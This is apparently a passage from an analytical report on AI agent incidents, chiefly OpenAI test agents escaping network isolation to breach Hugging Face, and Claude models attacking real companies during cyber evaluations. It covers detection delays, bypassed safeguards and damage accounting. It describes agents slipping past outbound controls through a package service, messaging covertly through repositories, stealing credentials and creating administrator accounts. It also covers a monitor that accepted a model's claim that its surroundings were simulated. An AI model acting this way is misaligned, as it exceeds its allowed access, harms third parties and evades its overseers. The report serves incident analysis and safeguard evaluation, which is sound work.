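The first interval depends on which act counts as its start. The agents posted the note of 12 May with credentials that OpenAI had given them, so posting it was not a break-in. If the interval starts with the escape to the internet on 26 May, someone noticed at about the same time. By the usual measure, OpenAI did far better than the 14-day median.

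OpenAI took much longer to understand what was happening, making the link to Hugging Face 55 days after the first sighting and 23 days after the June alert. The first sighting came more than six weeks before the breach, when Hugging Face's production system first leaked internal data to the agents at 04:38 on 11 July.

The best missed opportunity came on 27 June, when the tool flagged a scan for open network ports. Responders correctly traced the scan to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service to pass messages to each other and to get into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

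The responders on 27 June didn't dismiss the alert, but they misjudged how serious it was after finding out what was going on. False alarms are therefore a poor explanation for what happened, though they are common. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026 and that 94.1% of them were noise. Kutscher advises security teams to treat low-impact alerts as signs that a worse intrusion may follow, which would have been the right approach here.

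OpenAI responded quickly in July but did not fix enough. At 19:50 on 5 July, responders opened a security incident after finding unusual activity on the package service. They took the service offline, and a rebuilt version was running less than five and a half hours later. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild.

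At the time of the rebuild, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although the responders to the June alert had known about it for eight days. A report should therefore date the correct interpretation from when it reaches the people who can act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. That criticism is fair for May and June but a little harsh for July.

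The next alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, more than eight days after Hugging Face's first leak. The agents set it off by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Without that attack, OpenAI would have needed some other clue, so "eight days to detect" makes its monitoring look better than it was.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI recognised its own role only on 20 July, when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the stolen credentials.

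### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs 17,613 actions by the agents, beginning at 02:28 on 9 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the last came almost four and a half days later, at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. The Decoder's figure of two and a half days is closer to the length of the attack on Hugging Face's own systems, since the agents spent much of the first two days setting up elsewhere.

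About 58 hours passed between the first leak and the last action, so Hugging Face's dwell time was at most that long. This is very good by industry standards, but noze explains that several layers of Hugging Face's security system picked up the activity and nobody connected the signals or raised their priority during the attack.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted triage with correlating the signals and flagging the compromise. Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late. The disclosure was published on a Thursday and dates the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. By then the agents had spent the weekend moving through the company's clusters. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

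OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July fell on weekends. Thin staffing may have slowed the response, so a report should state who was on duty and what they had the authority to stop.

Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had done. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the attack commands it needed to analyse. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines. The company says this let it do in hours what would usually take days. Identifying the attacker took longer, about a week according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*. That fits the gap between 13 and 20 July.

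### Late discovery and fast response

The other two cases have very different timelines.

| Event | OpenAI's agents | Claude incidents disclosed in July | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First escape or attack | 26 May 2026 | April 2026 for the earliest | Not published |
| First signal | About 26 May | 23 July | Mid-September 2025 |
| Correct interpretation | 20 July | 24 July | Over the next ten days |
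| Containment begins | 5 July (failed), then 19 July | 23 July | Over the next ten days |
| Developer contacts victims | 20 July | 27 July | Over the next ten days |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | November 2025 |

Anthropic took 12 to 16 weeks to get a first signal of the earliest Claude incident, depending on when in April it happened. It then moved quickly, stopping all its cyber evaluations on the day it began its review, finding all three incidents the next day, and contacting the victims three days later. The January incident, which Anthropic found in August, had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

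OpenAI had early signals but was slow to understand them. Anthropic had no signal for months, then understood within a day what its models had done, though it took until September to understand why. The two companies therefore need different remedies. Better detection would have done little for OpenAI in June, while Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of its evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

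Containment can also come before anyone understands the incident. PyPI's automated security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, and removing the package did nothing about the credentials it had already collected.

Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the first interval for GTG-1002, because the company gives no start date. Anthropic reports only that the operators' cover story kept them undetected long enough to launch the campaign, and that their sustained activity eventually exposed them. A smaller or slower campaign might have gone undetected for longer.

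Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002 about two months after detecting the activity. It had notified affected organisations much earlier where it thought this appropriate, so the delay mattered less to them than to other defenders, who could have been watching for the same methods. Readers can't see this difference if a report gives only the publication date.

### Thirteen hours

Whether a given latency is acceptable depends on how fast the attacker works. Monitoring can prevent a particular harm only if

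time to signal + time to interpretation + time to containment < time the attacker needs

OpenAI's agents ran their first command at Hugging Face at 16:07 on 11 July and had administrative access across several clusters less than 13 hours later. Their last recorded action came about 46 hours after the first command, so Hugging Face probably took more than three times as long to respond as the agents took to gain that access. OpenAI's next alert came nearly eight days after the first command, more than 14 times as long as the agents took.

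Even a 13-hour limit may be too long. According to noze's summary, a stolen credential gave the agents administrator rights in several clusters at 22:43 that evening, about six and a half hours after the first command if the two companies' clocks agree.

Defenders have less time for reasons besides AI. Criminal groups often break in and then hand their access to another group, which may install ransomware. Kutscher found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. But agents can keep up their pace without sleep. On 11 July the agents carried out 7,677 actions, or more than five a minute, so a half-hour delay at that rate would have allowed about 160 more.

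Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, the agents had started reading 956 stored secrets (at 14:43), taken control of an underlying machine (at 15:59) and created a new administrator account (at 16:48).

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On that schedule, they would have paused the runs by 13:03 on 19 July, 100 minutes before the agents got to the secrets. The rule might have helped even more on 27 June if staff had rated that alert as severe, because the alarm was real and they would have had to pause the run. However, the target doesn't limit the first interval, because the first 30 minutes begin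 only once a monitor surfaces the activity.

A report also has to define containment. Responders deleted the new administrator account at 00:55 on 20 July. OpenAI had shut down the known workloads using that family of research models by 23 July, and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. Containment came between about six hours and ten days after the alert, depending on which of these events counts.

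GTG-1002's sample operations were fast enough for a victim to lose a database within a working day, whereas Anthropic took ten days to map the campaign. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 3 December that the US cybersecurity agency had issued guidance on the problem.

### Who noticed first

The time it took to detect an incident is hard to interpret without knowing who noticed first and how. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI recognised its own role. OpenAI had found the stolen credentials by 20 July, so it would probably have warned Hugging Face that day even if Hugging Face had not detected the intrusion. But the agents lost their access on 13 July only because Hugging Face cut it off, so without that detection they might have had access for another week.

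Many victims don't notice an intrusion themselves. The victim organisation was the first to find evidence in 52% of the 2025 cases that Kutscher describes, up from 43% in 2024. The two victims that Anthropic could reach in July didn't know about the intrusion until the company contacted them.

Anthropic made its own discovery through a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from the 12 to 16 weeks about how well Anthropic was monitoring its tests. If OpenAI had waited until October to publish, the delay might have been twice as long with the same monitoring.

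A long delay can also outlast the victim's evidence. Kutscher warns that companies that follow the standard practice of keeping logs for 90 days cannot trace intrusions that began earlier. If the victim of the January break-in followed this practice, it would have deleted the relevant logs by the start of May, three months before Anthropic found the incident, and would have had to rely on Anthropic's transcript to learn what the model had done.

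## Whether the safeguards worked

After an incident, people often conclude that the safeguards failed. That can mean any of four findings:

- **Absent:** nobody had put the safeguard in place, even if they thought they had.
- **Switched off on purpose:** someone disabled it for a reason, such as a capability test.
- **Present and failed:** it was on, and the harmful act got past it.
- **Present and worked late:** it stopped the activity, but only after the attack had partly succeeded.

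The remedies differ. A stronger firewall would have done nothing for the Claude incidents, where somebody had left the connection open.

When a safeguard works in time, there is usually no incident to report, so incident reports rarely mention such safeguards. A collection of incident reports therefore makes safeguards look less effective than they are.

### The main safeguards in each case

| Case | Safeguard | Finding |
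|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude's training to refuse attacks | Present and failed |
| GTG-1002 | Account monitoring | Present and worked late |
| OpenAI's agents | Network isolation | Present and failed |
| OpenAI's agents | Classifiers used in products | Switched off on purpose |
| OpenAI's agents | June security alert | Present and failed, since staff let the run continue |
| Claude incidents | Network isolation | Absent by mistake |
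| Claude incidents | Cyber classifiers | Switched off on purpose |
| Claude incidents | A monitor able to stop the run | Absent |
| Mythos 5's package | Removal by PyPI | Present and worked late |
| UK AISI tests | Network isolation | Switched off on purpose |
| UK AISI tests | Cyber classifiers | Switched off on purpose |
| UK AISI tests | Code review by a project's maintainer | Worked in time |

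The state of network isolation differed in each set of tests. OpenAI had it switched on, and on 9 July its outbound controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got round them through the package service. In the Claude incidents, no network isolation was in place. Anthropic conceded in August that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. AISI had deliberately opened its network, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs there.

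In GTG-1002, the operators' cover story got past Claude's training, and account monitoring caught them only after some break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers afterwards, so they were presumably already in place, but it doesn't specify whether they missed the attack or helped to expose it.

PyPI's response was faster than first reported. Anthropic originally wrote that the malicious package stayed up for about 90 minutes, then corrected this to less than an hour. Hakan (2026) checked PyPI's public change log for *Edition 14* of a journalist's newsletter and found that the registry had quarantined the package within 18 minutes. That is quick for a registry anyone can publish to, but it was still late because outside systems had already installed the package.

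### When the safeguard was off

If a safeguard was off, the report must establish whether it would have stopped the act. If it would have, the danger is mainly in tests, and the developer should concentrate on containing them. If it wouldn't have, customers may be relying on a safeguard that doesn't work against this behaviour.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July that, according to Anthropic, the company's guardrails would have blocked the behaviour. In September, Anthropic published the results of running several safeguards over the recorded runs from the three July incidents.

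| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cyber classifiers: turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode: actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor: actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged the run, no rate given |

The cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, since a single flag is enough to end a session. Anthropic tested three versions, and each triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, while processing the prompt and instructions. This was probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. The researchers also scored the models' actions without the instructions, which gave the figures of over 40%.

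Auto mode is a feature of Claude Code that checks each action an agent proposes, unless the user has already allowed it. If auto mode denies an action, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again. Anthropic thinks auto mode would have been broadly successful against Mythos 5, but did not run enough replays to learn how often the model would have got past it.

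Auto mode mostly failed on the internal research model. The run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and auto mode has instructions not to block such exercises.

The offline monitor reviews transcripts afterwards, so it could have alerted people sooner but could not have blocked anything. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 run because it accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. It did flag the internal model's run, but probably only because that model eventually noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it.

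Anthropic also reports that its new blocking monitor reliably catches these behaviours. The company built the monitor after the July incidents to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When the monitor detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### OpenAI's preliminary results

OpenAI tested both its filters and the setup around the model. The hundredfold drop described earlier is a preliminary result of those tests. OpenAI also describes it as a fall in the tendency to attack infrastructure "to less than one-percent relative to baseline".

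The figure of under 1% is relative to the baseline attack rate, not a share of all runs. If the baseline was 60%, the new rate would be under 0.6%, and if it was 5%, under 0.05%. OpenAI gives neither the baseline nor the number of runs. It attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness for Codex, its coding agent, in another, so it's unclear which product the figure describes. The experiments may also have used a different model from the one that led the attack, which OpenAI deactivated in July.

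A hundredfold drop in the tendency to attack might not make incidents a hundred times rarer. If the number of agents joining the attack on Hugging Face had fallen from 700 to seven, those seven might have failed without hundreds of others sharing discoveries. But they could still have done damage, because a single agent had found both the working credentials and the first way to read Hugging Face's files.

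OpenAI makes three further claims about its safeguards:

- Its production classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym outputs as unsafe.
- Auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.
- Its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

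The last claim is plausible, but a page to the security team would not necessarily have prevented the breach, as the June alert showed.

### Problems with "would have been blocked"

Both developers produced these results after the incidents, using cases they already knew. This weakens the results for Anthropic's blocking monitor more than those for its cyber classifiers and auto mode. Anthropic built the monitor in response to the July incidents, so it would be surprising if the monitor missed them, but it did not build the other two safeguards for this kind of failure.

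Three incidents are weak evidence of how well a safeguard works. If a safeguard catches a share *p* of incidents of a given kind, the chance that it catches three independent ones in a row is *p*³, which is 5% when *p* is about 37%. A perfect score on three incidents is therefore compatible with a safeguard that misses more than half of such incidents.

The classifiers' perfect score has another weakness. They triggered on the description of the exercise, before the models had done anything wrong, and would presumably have stopped thousands of harmless runs too. Discrimination, the ability to tell harmful runs from harmless ones, depends on a ratio:

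P(alarm given a harmful run) / P(alarm given a harmless run)

If a classifier flags every hacking exercise, the probability of an alarm is 100% whether or not the model is attacking a real company. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so an alarm is no evidence of a real attack. The scores for actions alone don't show whether alarms were more likely during a real attack, because many of the flagged turns came before the models reached the internet, when they were still doing the exercise as intended.

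This is a reasonable design for a public product. Most customers never ask a model to break into anything, so a filter that blocks nearly all offensive hacking barely affects them. But it would make testing hacking skill impossible, and Anthropic leaves its cyber classifiers and auto mode out of such tests because they flag so much. Saying that the classifiers would have blocked the incidents is therefore close to saying that the incidents would not have happened if nobody had run the tests.

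It is also little evidence of how the safeguards would perform against a deliberate attacker, who has no reason to announce an offensive exercise in the prompt. GTG-1002's operators hid their attack behind a cover story. The flags triggered by actions alone are more relevant to that threat than the early flag triggered by the instructions.

The figures for auto mode count actions, so a safeguard that denies 66% of actions doesn't necessarily stop 66% of attacks. It could stop every attack if it always denied the essential step, or none if the model always found another way. Asking the user after three denials in a row helps, but how much depends on the denial rate. If denials fell at random, a run of 1,000 actions would almost certainly include three in a row at a denial rate of 66%, but would have only about a 27% chance of doing so at 7%. Real denials probably come in clusters, which would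 change both figures. In an unattended test, there may also be nobody to answer.

False alarms can also make a safeguard less effective. In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs, six of which were harmful. A monitor that caught all six and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 1,416 alarms, of which only one in 236 would be real. Staff who have dismissed 200 false alarms are likely to dismiss the next alarm too. Anthropic found a similar problem with its training environments, where human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

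Neither developer published false-alarm rates with its test results. Anthropic does mention the high flag rate, and it reported that the offline monitor almost entirely missed its most serious incident. Reporting that failure makes the rest of Anthropic's results more credible.

### What a fair test needs

Developers should finalize a monitor's settings, including its instructions and alarm threshold, before testing it. Otherwise, they can pick whichever version suits the case. For example, when researchers hid Mythos 5's reasoning from Anthropic's offline monitor, the share of the model's actions that it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. But when they hid the internal model's reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing in that model's run.

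The people who built the monitor should not have seen the test cases. The cases should include harmless runs that closely resemble the harmful ones, because telling a break-in from a spreadsheet task is weak evidence that a monitor works. The report should give the share of harmful runs the monitor missed and the share of harmless runs it flagged. If the safeguard blocks actions, the runs also have to continue after each block to show whether the model finds a way around it.

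AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5 would be a good first test of a monitor, because the same model did the same exercise in all of them and took unsanctioned actions in only nine. Even if a monitor flagged all nine and none of the other 34, its true miss rate could be as high as 28% and its false-alarm rate as high as 8%, assuming the runs are independent. Anthropic has also known about these runs since August, so any monitor it has adjusted since then may already reflect them.

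Developers could find newer cases by testing their monitors on each other's incidents. Another company could already run its own monitor on the published Mythos 5 transcript. Sharing harmless runs would be just as useful, although companies have less reason to publish them.

An outside evaluator would be better placed to keep the cases secret. METR had to leave the effectiveness of safeguards out of its investigation of OpenAI's agents, and confirming the claims in OpenAI's report was also out of scope. It may be able to do more at Anthropic. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. It is not yet known whether METR will test the monitors this way.

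### The case for layers

Developers don't claim that any one safeguard is enough. Anthropic expects each safeguard to fail sometimes and relies on the others to limit the harm. OpenAI argues for several independent controls for each security objective, so that a group of agents would have to defeat all of them at once.

Two layered safeguards that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss only 4% if their failures are independent. If they always miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing and the combined miss rate stays at 20%.

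In Anthropic's results, auto mode denied two-thirds of Mythos 5's actions in a run that the offline monitor almost entirely missed, so the two together would have been much better than the monitor alone. In the internal model's run, auto mode denied little, and the monitor depended on the model's own writing about the harm. Both safeguards had trouble telling that attack from normal work, and a third that read the same transcript might well have too.

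OpenAI's isolation had a similar weakness in July, because one flawed package service was enough to bypass it. OpenAI has since added separate network controls for the sandbox and for the computing cluster around it, and is putting significantly more computing power into monitoring models' reasoning. A network control and a reasoning monitor are less likely to fail for the same reason than two monitors that read the same text.

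In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warned that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. AISI (2026) investigated why Mythos 5 misbehaved in its tests, but still insists that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. These positions are compatible, since a better-behaved model is less likely to test the sandbox's limits, and a sound sandbox restricts what the model can do if it misbehaves anyway.

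Network isolation is probably the most valuable safeguard for tests of hacking skill, because it can stay on without distorting the result. It doesn't have to distinguish intended attacks from unintended ones, since the model is free to attack anything inside the network and can't reach anything outside it. For tests that need the live internet, Anthropic plans to work out with outside testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

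## The damage actually done

A model can break into a company without costing anyone much, and a single stolen password can ruin a business. A report therefore has to follow an incident past the break-in and establish how far it got. Six stages lie between an attacker's ability to do harm and an actual loss:

- **Targeted:** a person or a model picks an organisation to attack.
- **Attempted:** the attacker acts against its systems.
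- **Entered:** the attacker gains access without permission.
- **Taken or changed:** the attacker copies, alters or deletes data, or stops a service from working.
- **Used:** someone exploits the result, for example by selling the data or breaking into another system.
- **People harmed:** someone loses money, privacy, safety or something else they value.

Each stage of an incident has its own count, often in its own unit. Suppose a gang's AI agent lists 200 clinics as targets, attacks 120, gets into six and copies data from two. The gang sells one clinic's 9,000 patient records, and fraudsters use them to steal from 40 patients. One newspaper could report that an AI agent targeted 200 clinics, another that 9,000 patients' records were sold, and a third that 40 people were defrauded. All three reports would be accurate, but a reader who combined the first two might picture about 45 records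 taken from each of 200 clinics, when all 9,000 came from one.

Attackers usually break into fewer targets than they attack, because most attacks fail. But one break-in can expose thousands of people, so the number of targets or break-ins doesn't establish the size of the loss.

Different parties also tend to hold the evidence for different stages. An AI developer can read the commands its model ran, so it knows most about attempts and entries. The victim is usually better able to establish what data was taken or changed. What a spy or fraudster did with the data afterwards may not appear in either company's records.

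### Kinds of damage

Security specialists sort damage to data and systems into three kinds: loss of confidentiality, when someone reads or copies data without permission; loss of integrity, when someone changes or deletes data or software; and loss of availability, when legitimate users can't access a system or its data. One act can do more than one kind of damage. For example, deleting a customer's account harms integrity and also makes the account unavailable to that customer.

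A report should then cover the money the victim lost, the cost of responding, and the harm to people. It should list the response cost separately because the victim has to pay it even if the intruder took nothing. The victim must investigate to find out whether anything was taken, and will probably replace its passwords and keys either way.

### From target to loss in the three cases

| Stage | GTG-1002 | OpenAI's agents | Claude incidents |
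|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | About 30 organisations | Hugging Face, with other services as stepping stones | One company that Claude took for its fictional target; others by search or accident |
| Attempted | About 30 organisations | About 17,600 recovered actions | About 9,000 targets scanned in one incident; no overall total |
| Entered | A small number | 41 production workers at Hugging Face, among other systems | 15 systems that ran a malicious package; production systems at three organisations; a fourth victim's machine |
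| Taken or changed | At least one database; no total | Four private code repositories and other private data copied; one private repository changed | Several hundred rows of one company's data; a user account apparently deleted |
| Used | Unknown | Stolen credentials, to get further in | Stolen credentials, to get further in |
| People harmed | Unknown | No known case | Loss of privacy for users of one company and for one other person |

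The most repeated number for GTG-1002 comes from the first two stages. Gizmodo quotes Anthropic as saying that the group tried to infiltrate "roughly thirty global targets and succeeded in a small number of cases". If that small number was between three and five, the success rate was 10 to 17 percent, and a headline about thirty hacked organisations would overstate the number of break-ins by a factor of six to ten.

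In a letter asking Anthropic to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) repeated the company's conclusion that the AI had gained access to "confirmed high-value intelligence targets". That phrase describes the organizations the group broke into but doesn't establish what it took. It would apply equally to an intruder who reached only a ministry's routine administrative files and to one who reached its diplomatic cables.

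GTG-1002 had the most clearly hostile aim of the three cases, and its damage is the least known. Spies usually try to avoid being noticed, and the harm may come years later, in a negotiation or a rival's product. Anthropic could see Claude sorting stolen data, but presumably not what the operators did with it afterward.

### What the agents took from Hugging Face

The figure of 17,600 actions measures the agents' activity. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's explanation that investigators recovered the actions from logs the agents had left on an outside computer, then grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The total includes the agents' two days of preparation, and it counts answers they submitted to the outside service as well as commands they ran. It leaves out anything the investigators couldn't recover. A single action might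 be listing the files in a folder or copying a private repository, so the total is almost useless for judging the loss.

Most of the known damage was to confidentiality. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the hacking test. They also read some records about customers' searches. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the five datasets are only the customer content, not the full reach of the intrusion. The agents also got into an internal database and read one stored secret that contained 136 keys. Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys.

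OpenAI's longer list of what the agents obtained includes credentials for Hugging Face's production database, private network and internal messaging, and dozens of keys to other companies' services. The agents ran code on all 41 workers, which were part of the system that processes datasets for users. The number of workers entered doesn't measure the damage, because entering one worker with the right credentials can expose more than entering forty without them.

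Some of the private data also ended up in public places. One agent encrypted a 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Another copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, and OpenAI doesn't mention whether those rows were encrypted. Outsiders could have downloaded them while they were up. OpenAI doesn't say how many did, so the report on this incident doesn't show how much of the taken data was used.

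The damage to integrity was smaller. Agents modified a private code repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the main code. This set off the repository's automated tests, which ran a small program that sent a signal to an outside address. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached a release. Counting only released software would leave this damage out, so a report is more complete if it counts any unauthorised change and records one altered repository, provided it also says that the change was never merged.

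The clearest loss of availability was at OpenAI itself, where the agents' traffic brought down the package service on 4 July. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or on the availability of its products.

A report on "the Hugging Face incident" should also count the harm to other companies' customers, which it could easily omit. The agents used somebody's account at "Organization 1" to store stolen material, and took full control of a container (a sealed-off software environment) that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal. Modal confirmed that the agents had not compromised its own platform.

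### Fifteen systems and 433 users

The Claude incidents had fewer victims, but the harm to individuals is easier to see. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 found 433 users in a real company's application, downloaded all their email addresses, and read private data that included chat histories. It also called the application's account-deletion function on one address. When researchers replayed the transcript to a point about 160 actions after that call and questioned the model, it replied that it had likely deleted a real user's record. Anthropic's summary also describes records as deleted, but the company's database or backups would be the best confirmation.

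That attack ended when the application's backend stopped responding. If the model caused the failure, the damage also includes lost availability, but Anthropic doesn't give the cause. Four runs attacked the same company, so adding up the rows from each run could count the same people four times. The model also found users with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. Investigators might therefore establish everything the company lost without knowing how much of it one run caused.

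In July, Anthropic reported that 15 real systems had downloaded and run the malicious package in the Mythos 5 incident. By September it believed that all 15 belonged to security vendors, who install new packages in sealed environments to find out whether they are dangerous. Fourteen of the systems probably lost little, but the other leaked working credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into the vendor's live database.

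None of these vendors was a target. Mythos 5 was trying to get a fictional company to install the package and had no information that the vendors existed. A report that started with a list of targets and traced what happened to each would have missed all of the vendors.

Some damage lasts after the model stops. The internal research model left a remote-control script on a victim's system, and the early version of Opus 4.6 changed settings on another system to make that system easier to enter. Until somebody removes the script or restores the settings, the next intruder may have less work to do.

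### The bill

Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic don't estimate the cost of these incidents in their reports, but they do list much of the work of responding. Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and went to the police, with staff working around the clock. OpenAI rebuilt a computing cluster, a database and storage. Its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories agents had used for messages. OpenAI also paid for outside lawyers and investigators, and lost the use of the research model that had done most of the damage.

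Part of the damage falls on people whose data the intruder never touched. Hugging Face recommended that its users replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. If 100,000 users each spent five minutes on this, the total would be about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work for one person, and none of it would appear in Hugging Face's financial accounts.

Even without a total cost, a report could usefully list staff hours, outside fees, hours of downtime and the number of credentials replaced, and identify which company bore each. This matters because, as Dubach observes, OpenAI ran the test and Hugging Face had to run the incident response.

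### "No evidence of harm"

In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It also described its container images and published packages as "verified clean". The two statements are easy to confuse, but the second is stronger because it means that investigators had checked those particular items and found them clean, not just that they hadn't come across a problem.

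How reassuring an empty search is depends on whether it would have found the harm. Let *p* be the probability of a theft before the search, and *s* the search's sensitivity to thefts. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a theft falls to

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose investigators put the probability of a theft at 50% before they search, and the search finds nothing. If the search would catch only one theft in five, the probability falls to 44%. If it would catch 95% of thefts, the probability falls to about 5%. After either search, a company could write that it found no evidence of theft, but only the second search is strong evidence that no theft took place.

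Evidence of no harm is harder to get for confidentiality than for integrity. If somebody alters a software package, investigators can compare it with a trusted copy, even months later. Copying a file leaves the file as it was, so the only traces may be in the logs. To rule out theft, a company needs:

- records of who read which data, and under which account;
- records of how much data left the network, and where it went;
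- coverage of every system the intruder could reach, from the first entry to the last;
- copies of these records in a place where the intruder could not edit or delete them.

This may be why Hugging Face could clear its packages within days, while it was still assessing whether customer or partner data had been affected. The technical reconstruction that named the five customer datasets came 11 days later. Hugging Face had been open about what it didn't yet know, but a reader who took "no evidence of tampering" to mean that customers' data was safe would have been wrong.

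Even the later findings have limits. Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its database and no writes to it from the machines it examined. Dubach calls these bounded findings, since data could have left without bulk extraction showing up in the reviewed logs. The same caution applies to OpenAI's statement that its investigation had not identified any effect on Organization 1 beyond the use of one account, because OpenAI presumably can't see most of Organization 1's logs. Modal was better placed to check its own platform, but it had a commercial reason to reassure customers.

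A report that says "we found no evidence of harm" is more useful if it also states which systems and dates investigators searched, what a theft would have looked like in the logs, and which logs were missing.

### Reach and persuasion

The same confusion between activity and damage occurs outside computer security. A covert influence operation can use AI to write ten thousand posts that nobody reads except the operation's own fake accounts. Ben Nimmo's Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020, ranks such operations by how far their messages spread:

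| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---:|---|
| 1 | One platform and one community |
| 2 | Several platforms or several communities, but not both |
| 3 | Several platforms and several communities |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside social networks |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat the message |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

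The scale doesn't take the number of posts into account. In 2024, OpenAI applied it to five covert operations that had used its models and placed none of them above Category 2. The scale is a useful check on alarming counts of AI-written posts, but it mostly measures reach, and a message can reach millions of people without changing their minds. To measure persuasion, researchers need to compare people who received the messages with similar people who didn't.

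Suppose researchers compare two uses of the same chatbot. In one group, the chatbot covertly argues against users' views on an economic policy for eight weeks, and opinion moves by one percentage point. In another, a single openly persuasive conversation moves opinion by 20 points.

The 20 points measure how much the chatbot can change the opinions of people who are already talking to it. They should not be reported as the damage an influence operation does, because an operation also has to get people to take part. If 2% of a population agreed to an openly persuasive conversation and nobody else changed their mind, average opinion would move by 0.4 points, less than the covert method achieved among its users. If the covert chatbot reached everybody, the open method would need 5% of the population to take part to match it.

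A one-point result wouldn't make covert persuasion harmless either. A shift that small could decide a close referendum if it carried over into votes, and people can't easily discount an argument if they don't know someone is trying to persuade them. An experiment like this would also cover only one policy, one chatbot and eight weeks, so its result might not hold for a different operation.

### Small damage and near misses

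Each of the three main cases did some harm, so none was strictly a near miss, but each may also have come close to doing much more. For example, one of OpenAI's agents planted a doctored software image in the package service under a trusted name. Another test could have downloaded and run it automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that any did, so that part of the incident was a near miss.

There is a good case for judging an incident by the harm it did. Someone could imagine almost any break-in becoming a disaster, so a report that ranks incidents by their worst imaginable outcome will rank nearly all of them at the top. Whatever kept the damage low may also keep it low next time. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do, and that it behaved somewhat cautiously.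 Anthropic likewise found that its models never pursued anything beyond the exercise they had been given. An intruder that wants only the answers to a test has little reason to wipe a database or demand a ransom.

But a harmless aim doesn't always prevent damage. Opus 4.7 was only looking for a flag when it apparently deleted someone's account. Schneier compares the Hugging Face attack with the Morris Worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released in 1988, and describes both as experiments that escaped the lab. The worm's author didn't intend any damage, but the program copied itself so often that it overwhelmed thousands of computers.

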